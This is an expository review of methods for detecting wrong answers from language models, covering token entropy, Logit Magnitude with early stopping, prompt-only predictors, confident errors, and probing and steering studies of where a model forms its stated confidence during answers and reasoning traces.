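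Agreement also can't separate right answers from wrong ones when a model keeps giving the same answer. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. Agreement was therefore identical across those questions and predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.500), while token entropy still reached 0.603. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant appears to cause this repetition. The raw version of Qwen3-14B gave ten equivalent answers to 1.0% of questions, and the assistant version did so for 28.5%.

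*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) extends the comparison to eight question sets and ten models. It combines the average and highest token entropy over one whole answer, and finds no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this approach and methods that require many samples.

When an answer starts immediately, first-token confidence cannot distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. It is calculated from the full set of token probabilities, not from the token the model picks, and those probabilities depend only on the prompt. Its within-question AUROC is therefore 0.5, the same as for a prompt-only probe. The probability of the chosen token would differ between attempts, but Gabriel and Wang's test could not show this difference because it graded one greedy answer per question.

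### Where an error first shows

The first token of an answer is less useful when the answer is a full sentence, because the mistake may come later. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied where errors become visible in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. They computed several scores at every token for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC here measures how well a score separates tokens inside the marked passages from tokens outside them.

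Entropy separated the first token of an unsupported passage from other tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, no score did much better than chance (0.5), because the rest of a wrong name or date is predictable from its start. Averaging over the whole answer can therefore hide a single uncertain token among many predictable ones. The result for first tokens also varied greatly between answers, so even a score measured at the first token will miss many errors.

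### Logit Magnitude

Zhu and colleagues designed a score that searches the answer for its most suspicious tokens. At each token, their Logit Magnitude takes the K largest logits (the raw scores before softmax), replaces any negative ones with zero, and measures the overall size of what remains:

uₜ = √( Σₖ max(zₖ, 0)² )

This formula is a reconstruction. The printed version puts the square root inside the sum, where it cancels the square and leaves a plain sum of positive logits. The accompanying text describes an L2 norm, which is the square root of a sum of squares, so Zhu and colleagues probably intended the version above. For two logits of 20 and 18, the norm is 26.9 and the plain sum is 38.

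The answer's score is the average of its M highest token scores. A high score counts as a sign that the answer is wrong.

That direction is surprising because a large logit seems to mean strong support for a token. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes that view. In its example, a model asked to name a US president gives "Barack" a probability of only 0.377 because many other names would also be correct, and a score based on probabilities would wrongly indicate ignorance. The paper argues that the size of the logits can distinguish ignorance from having many correct answers, since logits grow as a model trains on more examples. Logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), but the paper treats the larger pair as better supported. Logit Magnitude gives the larger pair a higher uncertainty score, 41.0 against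 26.9.

Zhu and colleagues argue that tokens with strong support have a large influence on the answer, so their reliability matters most. This is a reason to examine those tokens, but it doesn't explain why larger logits should mean more errors. A partial explanation is that the score rises when a token has strong rivals. Logits of 20 and 4 give a magnitude of 20.4, and raising the second to 18 increases the magnitude to 26.9 while making the choice less certain. The rest of the support is empirical. On the clinical questions in emrQA, the worst tenth of answers from Gemma and Qwen models had larger magnitudes than the best tenth.

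Neither interpretation has a firm basis in how models learn. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the usual training objective does not directly fix the logits' overall level. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes another score based on logits, acknowledges that the size of logits is meaningful only because of indirect constraints, such as how training starts and what it penalises. Ma and colleagues believe these constraints are strong enough to make size informative. Their score also does well in several of Zhu and colleagues' tests, but it includes a second term for how evenly support is spread over the candidates, so its success does not show which interpretation is right.

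### When to stop reading

Because Logit Magnitude depends only on the M highest-scoring tokens, it can stop once that group seems settled. Zhu and colleagues use a patience rule:

1. Add each new token to the group until the group has M members.
2. After that, if a new token scores higher than the lowest member, let it replace that member and set a counter to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
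4. Stop when the counter reaches W, or when the answer ends.

Suppose M is 2, W is 3, and the token scores are 5, 9, 7, 4, 6 and 3. The group starts as 5 and 9, and the third token replaces the 5, leaving 9 and 7. The next three tokens change nothing, so the rule stops after the sixth, with a score of 8. If the seventh token would have scored 12, it is not counted. The rule is a practical substitute for the condition in Zhu and colleagues' proof, that the remaining tokens would barely change the estimate. A run of W tokens that leaves the group unchanged makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

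The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B, together with those of the prompt-only network MetaUE.

| Questions | Tokens, whole answer | Tokens, early stopping | AUROC, early stopping | AUROC, MetaUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 19.4 | 16.3 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 15.7 | 11.7 | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| emrQA (clinical notes) | 43.3 | 38.2 | 0.770 | 0.733 |

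Reading the whole answer would have given an AUROC of 0.793 on CoQA and 0.751 on NewsQA, so stopping early barely reduces predictive accuracy. But it saves only three to five tokens per answer, or 16% of the tokens on CoQA, 25% on NewsQA and 12% on emrQA. Sampling-based semantic entropy was slightly better on NewsQA, with an AUROC of 0.761, and much worse on emrQA, with 0.667.

The saving is small partly because the rule cannot stop an answer before token M + W. Zhu and colleagues suggest M = 5 or 10 and W of about 2M when there are no graded examples for tuning. With M = 5 and W = 10, the earliest possible stop is the fifteenth token, close to the end of a typical answer in these tests. The rule also saves tokens only on answers that the operator abandons, because the model still has to finish an answer with a good score.

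### Medical records

Zhu and colleagues got good results on CoQA and NewsQA from a short part of the answer and a few of its tokens. The best M was 3 to 10 on CoQA and 1 to 5 on NewsQA. On emrQA, AUROC rose more gradually as they used more of the answer, and the best M was about 20 to 50. They suggest that uncertainty in medical text is spread over many specialised terms, whereas a news answer may depend on one name or number.

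At M = 50, the rule cannot stop before the fiftieth token, and Qwen3.5-4B's answers averaged only 43 tokens. Early stopping therefore rarely applies, and the score becomes close to a plain average over the answer. A signal that works early on one kind of question may need a much longer prefix on another.

### MetaUE learns from Logit Magnitude

MetaUE predicts Logit Magnitude from the question alone. Zhu and colleagues first run the language model on the training questions and record the early-stopped scores. An existing text encoder, left unchanged, then turns each question into a vector. A small two-layer network learns to predict the recorded score from that vector by minimising the squared error.

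This procedure requires no graded answers, which are expensive to collect in medicine, but training on grades gave better results when they were available. On all three question sets, Logit Magnitude was a better training target than self-certainty or the score by Ma and colleagues.

MetaUE does not receive the language model's hidden states, so it can learn about a particular model only from the scores it is trained to imitate. A transfer test suggests that it learns rather little that is specific to that model. Versions trained on Gemma4-4B's scores predicted Qwen3.5-4B's errors with an AUROC of 0.705 to 0.723 across the three sets, compared with 0.717 to 0.733 for versions trained on Qwen's own scores. Much of what MetaUE detects apparently makes a question hard for both models. Transfer was worse in the other direction. Versions trained on Qwen's scores predicted Gemma's errors with an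 AUROC of 0.576 to 0.675, compared with 0.617 to 0.719 for versions trained on Gemma's own scores.

### The failure on Llama 3

Logit Magnitude did not work well for every model. On emrQA with Llama 3 8B, Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the remaining answers as they rejected more of the most uncertain ones. The average accuracy was 0.548 with Logit Magnitude and 0.602 with self-certainty. The 3B version showed a similar gap, and when they plotted its magnitudes token by token, the curves for the best and worst tenths of its answers nearly coincided. On NewsQA, Logit Magnitude reached an AUROC of 0.739 for the 8B model, so the problem seems to come from the combination of model and subject.

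Zhu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on human feedback made Llama 3's probabilities on medical questions sharp and its logits similarly high for both right and wrong answers. They propose rescaling the logits with a temperature as a possible fix, but that would divide every logit magnitude by the same number and so leave AUROC unchanged. A fix would have to treat some answers or tokens differently from others.

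Newer Gemma and Qwen models did not show this failure. An operator would still need to check the score on each new combination of model and subject, including whether high values go with wrong answers.

### Errors made with confidence

All of these scores rely on the model showing some uncertainty when it is wrong. If a model puts 97% of its probability on the wrong name, first-token confidence is high and ten samples will mostly agree. Gabriel and Wang say they do not expect their score to catch such errors.

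One might assume that a model makes confident errors only when it has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, show that they also occur when the model can give the right answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, and keep it only if all six answers are correct.
2. Ask it again after an introduction that gives no information about the answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
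3. Keep the questions that the model now gets wrong with greedy decoding.
4. Measure certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy.

They chose the cut-off between certain and uncertain that best separated correct answers from errors, using equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Assistant versions of the models were more often certain when they were wrong. In the child version, about 20% of the raw Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the assistant model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

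These errors do not look random. When Mistral's assistant version answered TriviaQA questions, 36% of the questions with confident errors (by first-token probability) under either of the two introductions had them under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 8%. Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low left many of the confident errors in place. A stricter cut-off would catch more of them but also reject more correct answers.

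The result might depend on the Alice and Bob introduction, which is artificial. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts, including ordinary requests for help and careful instructions to be accurate. Across all the prompt types tested, models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they could answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked directly, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Under the natural prompts, between 9% and 43% of such errors were confident, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of confidence.

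Confident errors of this kind are still a small share of all answers. On TriviaQA, the raw Mistral model wrongly answered about 5% of the questions it knew. About 18% of those errors had high first-token probability, which works out to just under 1% of known questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figures were 9% and 40%, or nearly 4% of known questions. These estimates leave out errors where the model never had the right answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) notes that a model that has learned something false can also be confident and consistent, and suggests comparing answers with outside evidence as the most direct check.

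Letting models say "I don't know" removes many errors but leaves the confident ones. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied this with two open models on factual questions. They rephrased each question the model had got wrong and called an error persistent if no version produced either the right answer or an admission of doubt. Without a prompt to admit doubt, 36% of the errors were persistent. A prompt offering "I don't know" as an option reduced this to 4%. But seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the persistent errors that remained, compared with about a third without the prompt. The detectors differed greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any single method.

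Newer and much stronger models also make confident errors, at least on a related task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether text contained false or unsupported statements and recorded their confidence in each verdict. GPT-6 Sol's wrong verdicts, like its correct ones, fell most often in the highest confidence range. A more specialised judge, clef, did better, with only 10% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above.

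Hidden states seem to carry some information that output probabilities lack. Kim and colleagues found that detectors using internal states were better at finding persistent errors than other uncertainty-based detectors. In the *HACK* experiments, a probe on hidden states from the fifteenth layer handled confident errors better than methods based on certainty or prompting. The probe improved further when confident errors made up 65% of the errors in its training data, but it still missed many of them.

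## Where the model forms the confidence it reports

It is unclear whether a model computes its stated confidence while it answers or only when asked for it. A probe might be able to read the rating before the request, perhaps even before the answer is complete, but only if the model computes it while answering.

A team at Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. Under the cached hypothesis, the model forms a confidence signal as it produces the answer, stores it in the hidden states and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model works out the rating from the question and answer only at the end of that request.

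The team also asked what the rating measures. In a first-order account, a term from decision neuroscience, confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer, which for a language model means the token probabilities. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer. The difference matters for catching mistakes because, with greedy decoding, the probability of the chosen token can be low but never lower than that of another token, whereas a separate evaluation could favour a different one.

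The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, which answered 77.4% of its TriviaQA questions correctly. The team then showed the model each question with its own answer, followed by a request to choose one of ten confidence categories. The model can attend only to earlier text, so any confidence signal in the hidden state at the line break after the answer must have formed before the request.

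One weakness of the design is that the prompt begins by telling the model it will see a question and its earlier answer, which might trigger some evaluation. The experiments are therefore better evidence that confidence forms before the model is asked to report it than that it forms during ordinary answering.

### Steering, patching, noising and swapping

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about confidence, but only an intervention can show that the rating depends on it. The team's first intervention was steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer and position:

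h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the average hidden state of 25 answers with the highest ratings minus that of 25 answers with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so v could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The team scaled v to 3% of the typical length of a hidden state and set α to 2 or 5 to raise confidence, and to −2 or −5 to lower it. The table shows where this changed the rating.

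| Position of the steered token | Effect on the rating | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | None | – |
| First token of the answer | None | – |
| Last token of the answer | Yes | – |
| Line break after the answer | Yes | 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | None | – |
| Last token of the prompt, where the rating begins | Yes | 30–35 |

The signal that drives the rating therefore appears between the first and last tokens of the answer. These answers were usually only a few tokens long, so the signal appears quickly, but still too late to help anyone stop a short answer early. First-token confidence is already available at the last position before the answer, and it predicts correctness well on similar questions. The lack of an effect at that position applies only to the confidence the model later reports.

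A steering vector computed from 50 examples could also fail because it is a poor estimate, and the result at the first answer token comes only from steering. For the position before the answer, the team repeated the test with patching and noising and again found no effect.

Patching tests whether one hidden state is enough to restore a rating. The team replaced the answer's token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other questions. On 200 answers with high ratings, this drove confidence down to the lowest category. They then put back the original hidden state at one position and one layer, and calculated

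recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered essentially none (−1.4%). If corruption had lowered a rating from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the last prompt token recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but only after layer 30, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from that token's final state.

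Noising tests the reverse, whether removing the information disrupts the rating. The team replaced the hidden state at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. Replacing it at the line break partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, as did replacing it at the last prompt token after layer 30. Replacing it at the token after the line break had no effect.

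These results don't show whether the hidden state at the line break carries confidence or only the content of the answer. To separate the two, the team transplanted that state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between answers with similar confidence changed the rating much less, even though they also brought in content from another answer. The shift toward the transplanted answer's confidence was largest at layer 26.

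### The route from the answer to the rating

To trace how the signal travels, the team blocked attention between chosen positions, so that one token could not use information from another. They used a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time.

Blocking the last prompt token's attention to the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token, which counts against the just-in-time hypothesis. Blocking the same token's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect earlier, at layers 22 to 28. This order fits a path from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

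The path is less clear with the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the rating. Blocking the direct link between the two had no effect, but preventing every later token from attending to the line break changed 20% of ratings. The signal probably reaches the rating through the tokens in between.

Another test with the long prompt suggests that the line break is not the only source. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% changed. The tokens of the request may therefore also gather information from the answer, which would be a form of on-demand computation that the team's definition of just-in-time does not cover. The team calls cached retrieval the dominant pathway in these experiments but does not claim it is the only one.

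### How little token probabilities explain

If the first-order account were right, token probabilities should predict the rating well. The team measured this with R², the share of the variation in ratings that a linear model predicts on examples it was not trained on. The paper contains several R² figures that measure different things.

| Predictor of the rating | R² | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
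| Mean log probability of the answer's tokens | 0.049 | Rating given in the same run as the answer |
| Mean log probability of the answer's tokens | 0.084 | Rating given when the answer was shown again |
| Six summaries of those log probabilities | 0.100 | Rating given when the answer was shown again |
| Hidden state at the line break, layer 40 | 0.38 | Only what it adds to the six summaries |
| Hidden state at the line break | about 0.75 | Total, in a separate fit |
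| Hidden state before the answer | about 0.2 | Total, in the same separate fit |

The 0.38 and the 0.75 are not interchangeable. Adding 0.38 to the 0.10 from the log probabilities gives 0.48, well short of 0.75. Much of the gap is probably due to the different penalties the two fits used against overfitting. A weak penalty matters when a model has 5,376 inputs and only 3,000 examples.

In either fit, the state after the answer explains far more of the rating than the token probabilities do. The comparison is slightly biased against the first-order account, because all six summaries use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer but not those of the alternatives. The state before the answer determines the probabilities of every possible first token, and it explained about 0.2, which is twice as much as the six summaries but still much less than the 0.75 for the state after the answer.

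The mean token log probability nevertheless predicted whether the answer was correct slightly better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The two scores could still draw on different information, even though they are about equally accurate.

### An exception in a reasoning model

The team found the same general pattern with numerical ratings, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They also tested Magistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers that writes a reasoning trace before its answer. It rated about 92% of its trivia answers "Almost certain".

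In Magistral, restoring the hidden state at the line break again brought back confidence after the team corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer. Swapping that state between answers also shifted the rating, mainly upward. But adding noise to the line break had no more effect than adding noise to the token after it. The line break was sufficient to produce a confident rating, but not necessary.

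Probes predicted the eventual rating increasingly well over the course of the trace and did best at its last token, where they did about as well as at the line break, so the last prompt token could presumably draw on the trace when the line break was missing. These probes predicted the rating, which was nearly always the same category, so the result does not establish that a probe could predict correctness from the reasoning.

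### Confidence before a multiple-choice answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to contradict this timing. In the study, Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions with four possible answers, and later answered them again with a fifth option, to abstain. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of questions. Steering the last token before the answer raised this to 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and lowered it to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

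The hidden state before the answer also predicted two confidence scores from the version without an abstention option: the stated confidence (R² = 0.39) and the probability of the chosen option after a temperature adjustment fitted on other questions (R² = 0.58). But a probe at the same position predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59.

This position probably contains so much confidence information because the prompt already includes all four options, which the network can compare before it answers. With an open question, the model has no written answer to evaluate until it produces one. A control supports this explanation. At the last token of the question, just before the options, the hidden state explained none of the variation in either score.

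The steering results also differ because of where each experiment steered the model. In the abstention experiment, the model chose between answering and abstaining at the steered token. In the trivia experiment, the token before the answer was far from where the model wrote its rating. A fairer comparison is with the last token of the rating prompt, where steering worked in the same range of layers. The abstention study also derived its steering vectors by contrasting questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so one would roughly expect steering to shift the model toward or away from abstention.

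The studies differed in their questions and the outcomes they measured, as well as in format. The later signal also remains when the prompt includes the answer options. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, restoring the line break after the answer recovered some of the lost confidence, although the swap experiment gave less clear results. A cleaner test would use the same questions with and without options, steer the token before the answer, and measure the later rating in both cases.

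The probe may predict correctness poorly because these multiple-choice questions give Gemma few signs of whether it is right. The adjusted token probability did little better than the probe on them, at 0.62, and stated confidence reached only 0.53. A position before the answer can be informative, since the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did much better from the prompt alone. Confidence can control whether a model answers even when it predicts correctness poorly.

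### Noticing an error and correcting it

If a separate process evaluates the finished answer, that process should help the model notice its mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question, judged its answer right or wrong with a single letter, and then answered again. It marked 98% of its correct answers as right, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the model judged its answer right or wrong.

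| Predictor | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.665 | 0.530 |
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Both, plus whether the answer was correct | 0.908 | 0.715 |
| Probe at the line break after the answer | 0.986 | 0.958 |

Among wrong answers, token probabilities barely distinguished the errors the model would detect from those it would miss. Stated confidence separated the two much better, as the second-order account predicts. The probe did better still, even though it reads the line break, which comes before the request for a verdict.

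An AUROC of 0.986 would be extraordinary for predicting correctness, but the target here is the verdict, which is often wrong. A score that matched the verdict perfectly would have an AUROC for correctness of only

(1 + 0.98 − 0.68) / 2 = 0.65

because the model approves most of its errors. An operator who wants to catch errors should therefore train a probe on graded answers, not on the model's opinion of them.

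The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were correct. The probe predicted which of these changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while a combination of the model's stated confidence, token probabilities and verdict did no better than chance (0.475). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROCs were 0.679 and 0.575. The signal is weak, but it suggests the hidden state contains some information about whether the model can do better.

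Because each question had only one initial answer, the probe's signal could still reflect the question rather than the particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore estimated the model's success rate on each question from 20 samples and included it in the comparison. The probe still improved the prediction of whether the second answer would be correct, raising the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. The high starting figure suggests that this analysis also included many cases that were easier to predict because the model kept its initial answer.

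They also found that the direction a probe used to predict the verdict was almost at right angles to the one used to predict the success rate, with a cosine of 0.007. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions are typically almost at right angles too, with a cosine of about 0.014 in size.

Interventions gave results similar to those for stated confidence. Corrupting the answer nearly eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its d′, which measures this ability and is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to correctness, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring a single position recovered about 100% of this loss for the last answer token (layer 15), 74% for the line break (layer 30) and 107% for the last prompt token (layer 35).

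However, removing the information at the line break alone had no detectable effect. Removing it at the last answer token alone left a d′ of 0.82 at layer 27, and removing it at both positions reduced d′ to 0.31. The two positions evidently carry overlapping information, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other.

### Being right and standing by an answer

The model's state after it answers may track its commitment to the answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then later had them choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". For four models without reasoning traces, on two multiple-choice question sets, the rating category predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC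 was 0.13 for the ratings and 0.02 for adjusted token probabilities.

That difference could arise even if the rating were only an estimate of correctness, because if a model withholds every answer it rates below some cut-off, the ratings predict its decisions perfectly, even when the ratings are inaccurate. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the decision, but its ability to predict correctness fell almost to chance. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the hidden state after the answer also reflected the later decision more than whether the answer was correct.

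So although the network does seem to evaluate the finished answer at the line break, the result may reflect how likely the model is to keep that answer more than how good the answer is. How much it reflects each depends on the task. On open trivia questions, Gemma 3's stated confidence predicted correctness nearly as well as its token probabilities did (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.76), but on the multiple-choice sets the token probabilities were clearly better.

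Ratings can also become inflated between the stored signal and the written number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors in two models with 3 billion parameters. They selected cases in which replacing the wrong answer with the right one lowered the model's preference for high ratings, although a sound evaluation would have raised it. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, pushed the rating upward at the last prompt token. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones.

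Steering those components reduced Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. A lower calibration error does not necessarily mean the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The finding is compatible with a cached signal, since the late components could distort the signal as they retrieve it. It also means a probe on the earlier state might avoid some of the inflation in the written rating.

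### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. Probes could read both correctness and stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering, patching and noising there did not change the confidence rating. In the error-detection study, patching and noising there did not change the verdict either.

A probe can predict correctness from information that the model doesn't use to compute its confidence rating. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and the rest of the network computes the rating as 2a. If b also tends to be high when the answer is correct, a probe can predict correctness from b, even though changing b doesn't affect the rating. Such unused information is common in real networks, because attention copies information to many positions and later layers use only some of it.

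An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. Noising the line break did not change Gemma's verdicts, even though patching showed that the state there could restore them, because the last answer token held a second copy of the information. There is stronger evidence that the token after the line break doesn't contribute to the rating or the verdict, since neither removing nor restoring its state made a difference to them. The model might still use that state for something else.

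The position before the answer has only a weak influence on stated confidence, but a probe of its hidden state can still predict whether the answer will be correct, because predicting errors only requires a readable signal. Causal evidence matters more for changing the model's behaviour, for example by steering it toward lower ratings when it is likely to be wrong.

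## Reading hidden states during a long reasoning trace

A short factual answer has only a few positions where a probe could read the hidden state, while a long reasoning trace has thousands.

Researchers usually train these probes on finished traces:

1. Let the model answer a set of questions, keep the full traces and grade the answers.
2. Choose the positions to read. These can be fixed token counts, such as 4, 48 or 512 tokens into the trace, or points in the text, such as the end of each paragraph.
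3. Run each trace through the model again and store the hidden states at those positions. A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over the finished trace reproduces the states the model had while writing it.
4. Label each stored state as leading to a correct or an incorrect answer.
5. Train a probe, often a separate one for each position, and test it on new questions.

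Step 4 requires choosing whether to label each position by the correctness of the final answer or of the next answer to appear. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a model first reaches 12, switches to 15 after a faulty check and finally returns to 12. Final-answer labels mark every position as correct, but next-answer labels mark the stretch leading to 15 as incorrect. Final-answer labels suit an operator who wants to abandon failing attempts, while next-answer labels suit one deciding whether to accept the answer the model has just reached.

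### Checking intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used next-answer labels. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at phrases such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively", which often mark a new line of reasoning. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to look for an answer in each chunk and compare it with the correct one. They then merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest one that had an answer, so every chunk had an intermediate answer and a label.

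The probe was a small neural network that read the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk. The tuning process selected a linear version in 15 of 24 pairings of model and question set. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model trained on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Questions | Intermediate answers correct (training set) | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) |
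|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| AIME (harder competition) | 35% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic (logic questions) | 44% | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The probe ranked mathematical answers well, and on GSM8K and MATH its scores were close to true probabilities. On AIME it was 85% accurate, but only 37% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted only 38% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 12% of the test answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have given a higher accuracy, about 88%.

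A probe trained on MATH worked equally well on GSM8K (AUROC 0.83). On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well (0.76), but its calibration error rose to 0.28. On KnowLogic its AUROC was only 0.63. As with the prompt-only probes, an operator would need graded examples from a new subject before using the scores as probabilities.

### The rise just before an answer

Zhang and colleagues also read the hidden state at the end of each paragraph within a chunk, before its answer was complete. On MATH, accuracy reached 79% at the end of the chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower 95% of the way through. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

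The probe's results from the middle of a chunk are weak. In the main MATH test, its accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 70% of the intermediate answers were correct, so accepting every answer would do about as well as the probe's 69% accuracy at the halfway point. The probe may still have ranked answers better than chance at that point, because its training weighted correct and incorrect answers differently instead of maximizing raw accuracy.

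The late improvement may simply be because a model's hidden state must contain what it needs to produce the answer just before writing it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) measured this effect in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using logic puzzles with several candidate answers. Their probe predicted which candidate would be the final answer, not whether it would be correct. Its accuracy was 18%, which is chance level, sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first named the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

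They also read the hidden state just before the model named a candidate that it would later reject. A probe trained to predict the next candidate identified it 97% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right only 22% of the time. A good prediction at such a position may therefore reflect the next few words instead of a settled decision. But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with a probe that could use the whole prefix, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. The two tests differed in model, questions and probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

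Most of the prefixes that Zhang and colleagues used also contained an earlier answer. The 491 MATH test traces contained 3,380 chunks, and only the first chunk in each trace came before the model had stated an answer, so about 85% came after. In those later chunks, the probe could rely on signs that the model was confirming an earlier result. These experiments show that hidden states help to check answers during a trace, but they are weaker evidence that correctness can be predicted before any answer exists.

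### Early exit with a probe

Scoring intermediate answers can shorten some traces. Zhang and colleagues cut each finished MATH trace from R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 shortened the traces by 19% and kept accuracy at 88.6%, the same as with the full traces. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of chunks and used a similar number of tokens.

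A live system might save fewer tokens, because Zhang and colleagues worked with finished traces and with chunks that Gemini had helped to define. During generation, a word such as "wait" shows that a chunk has ended only after the next one has begun, and the system also needs a way to recognise that the chunk contains an answer. The method saves tokens by stopping traces that have reached a promising answer. Failing attempts that never reach the threshold run to the end, even though an early warning should catch these attempts.

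### Four tokens into the trace

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used final-answer labels and read hidden states much earlier in the trace. Qwen3-8B answered 1,500 MATH problems in its reasoning mode with greedy decoding. Half the problems came from difficulty levels 1 and 2, where it solved 85.1%, and half from levels 4 and 5, where it solved 32.1%. At ten points from 4 to 512 tokens into the trace, David pooled the hidden states of the last four tokens, compressed the result to at most 128 numbers, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer would be right.

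The probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens. The best combination of next-token entropy and prefix length reached 0.59 after eight. David concluded that reasoning models assess their own chances within the first few tokens.

Four tokens contain little more than an opening phrase, so the hidden state at that point must mostly reflect the question. The mix of problems can produce a high AUROC by itself. Given the two success rates, 72.6% of correct answers came from easy problems, as did 18.0% of incorrect ones. A score that recorded only whether a problem was easy or hard would therefore have an AUROC of

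(1 + 0.726 − 0.180) / 2 = 0.77

After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. The probe therefore detected more than which group a problem belonged to, but its accuracy may still partly reflect difficulty, which also varies within each group.

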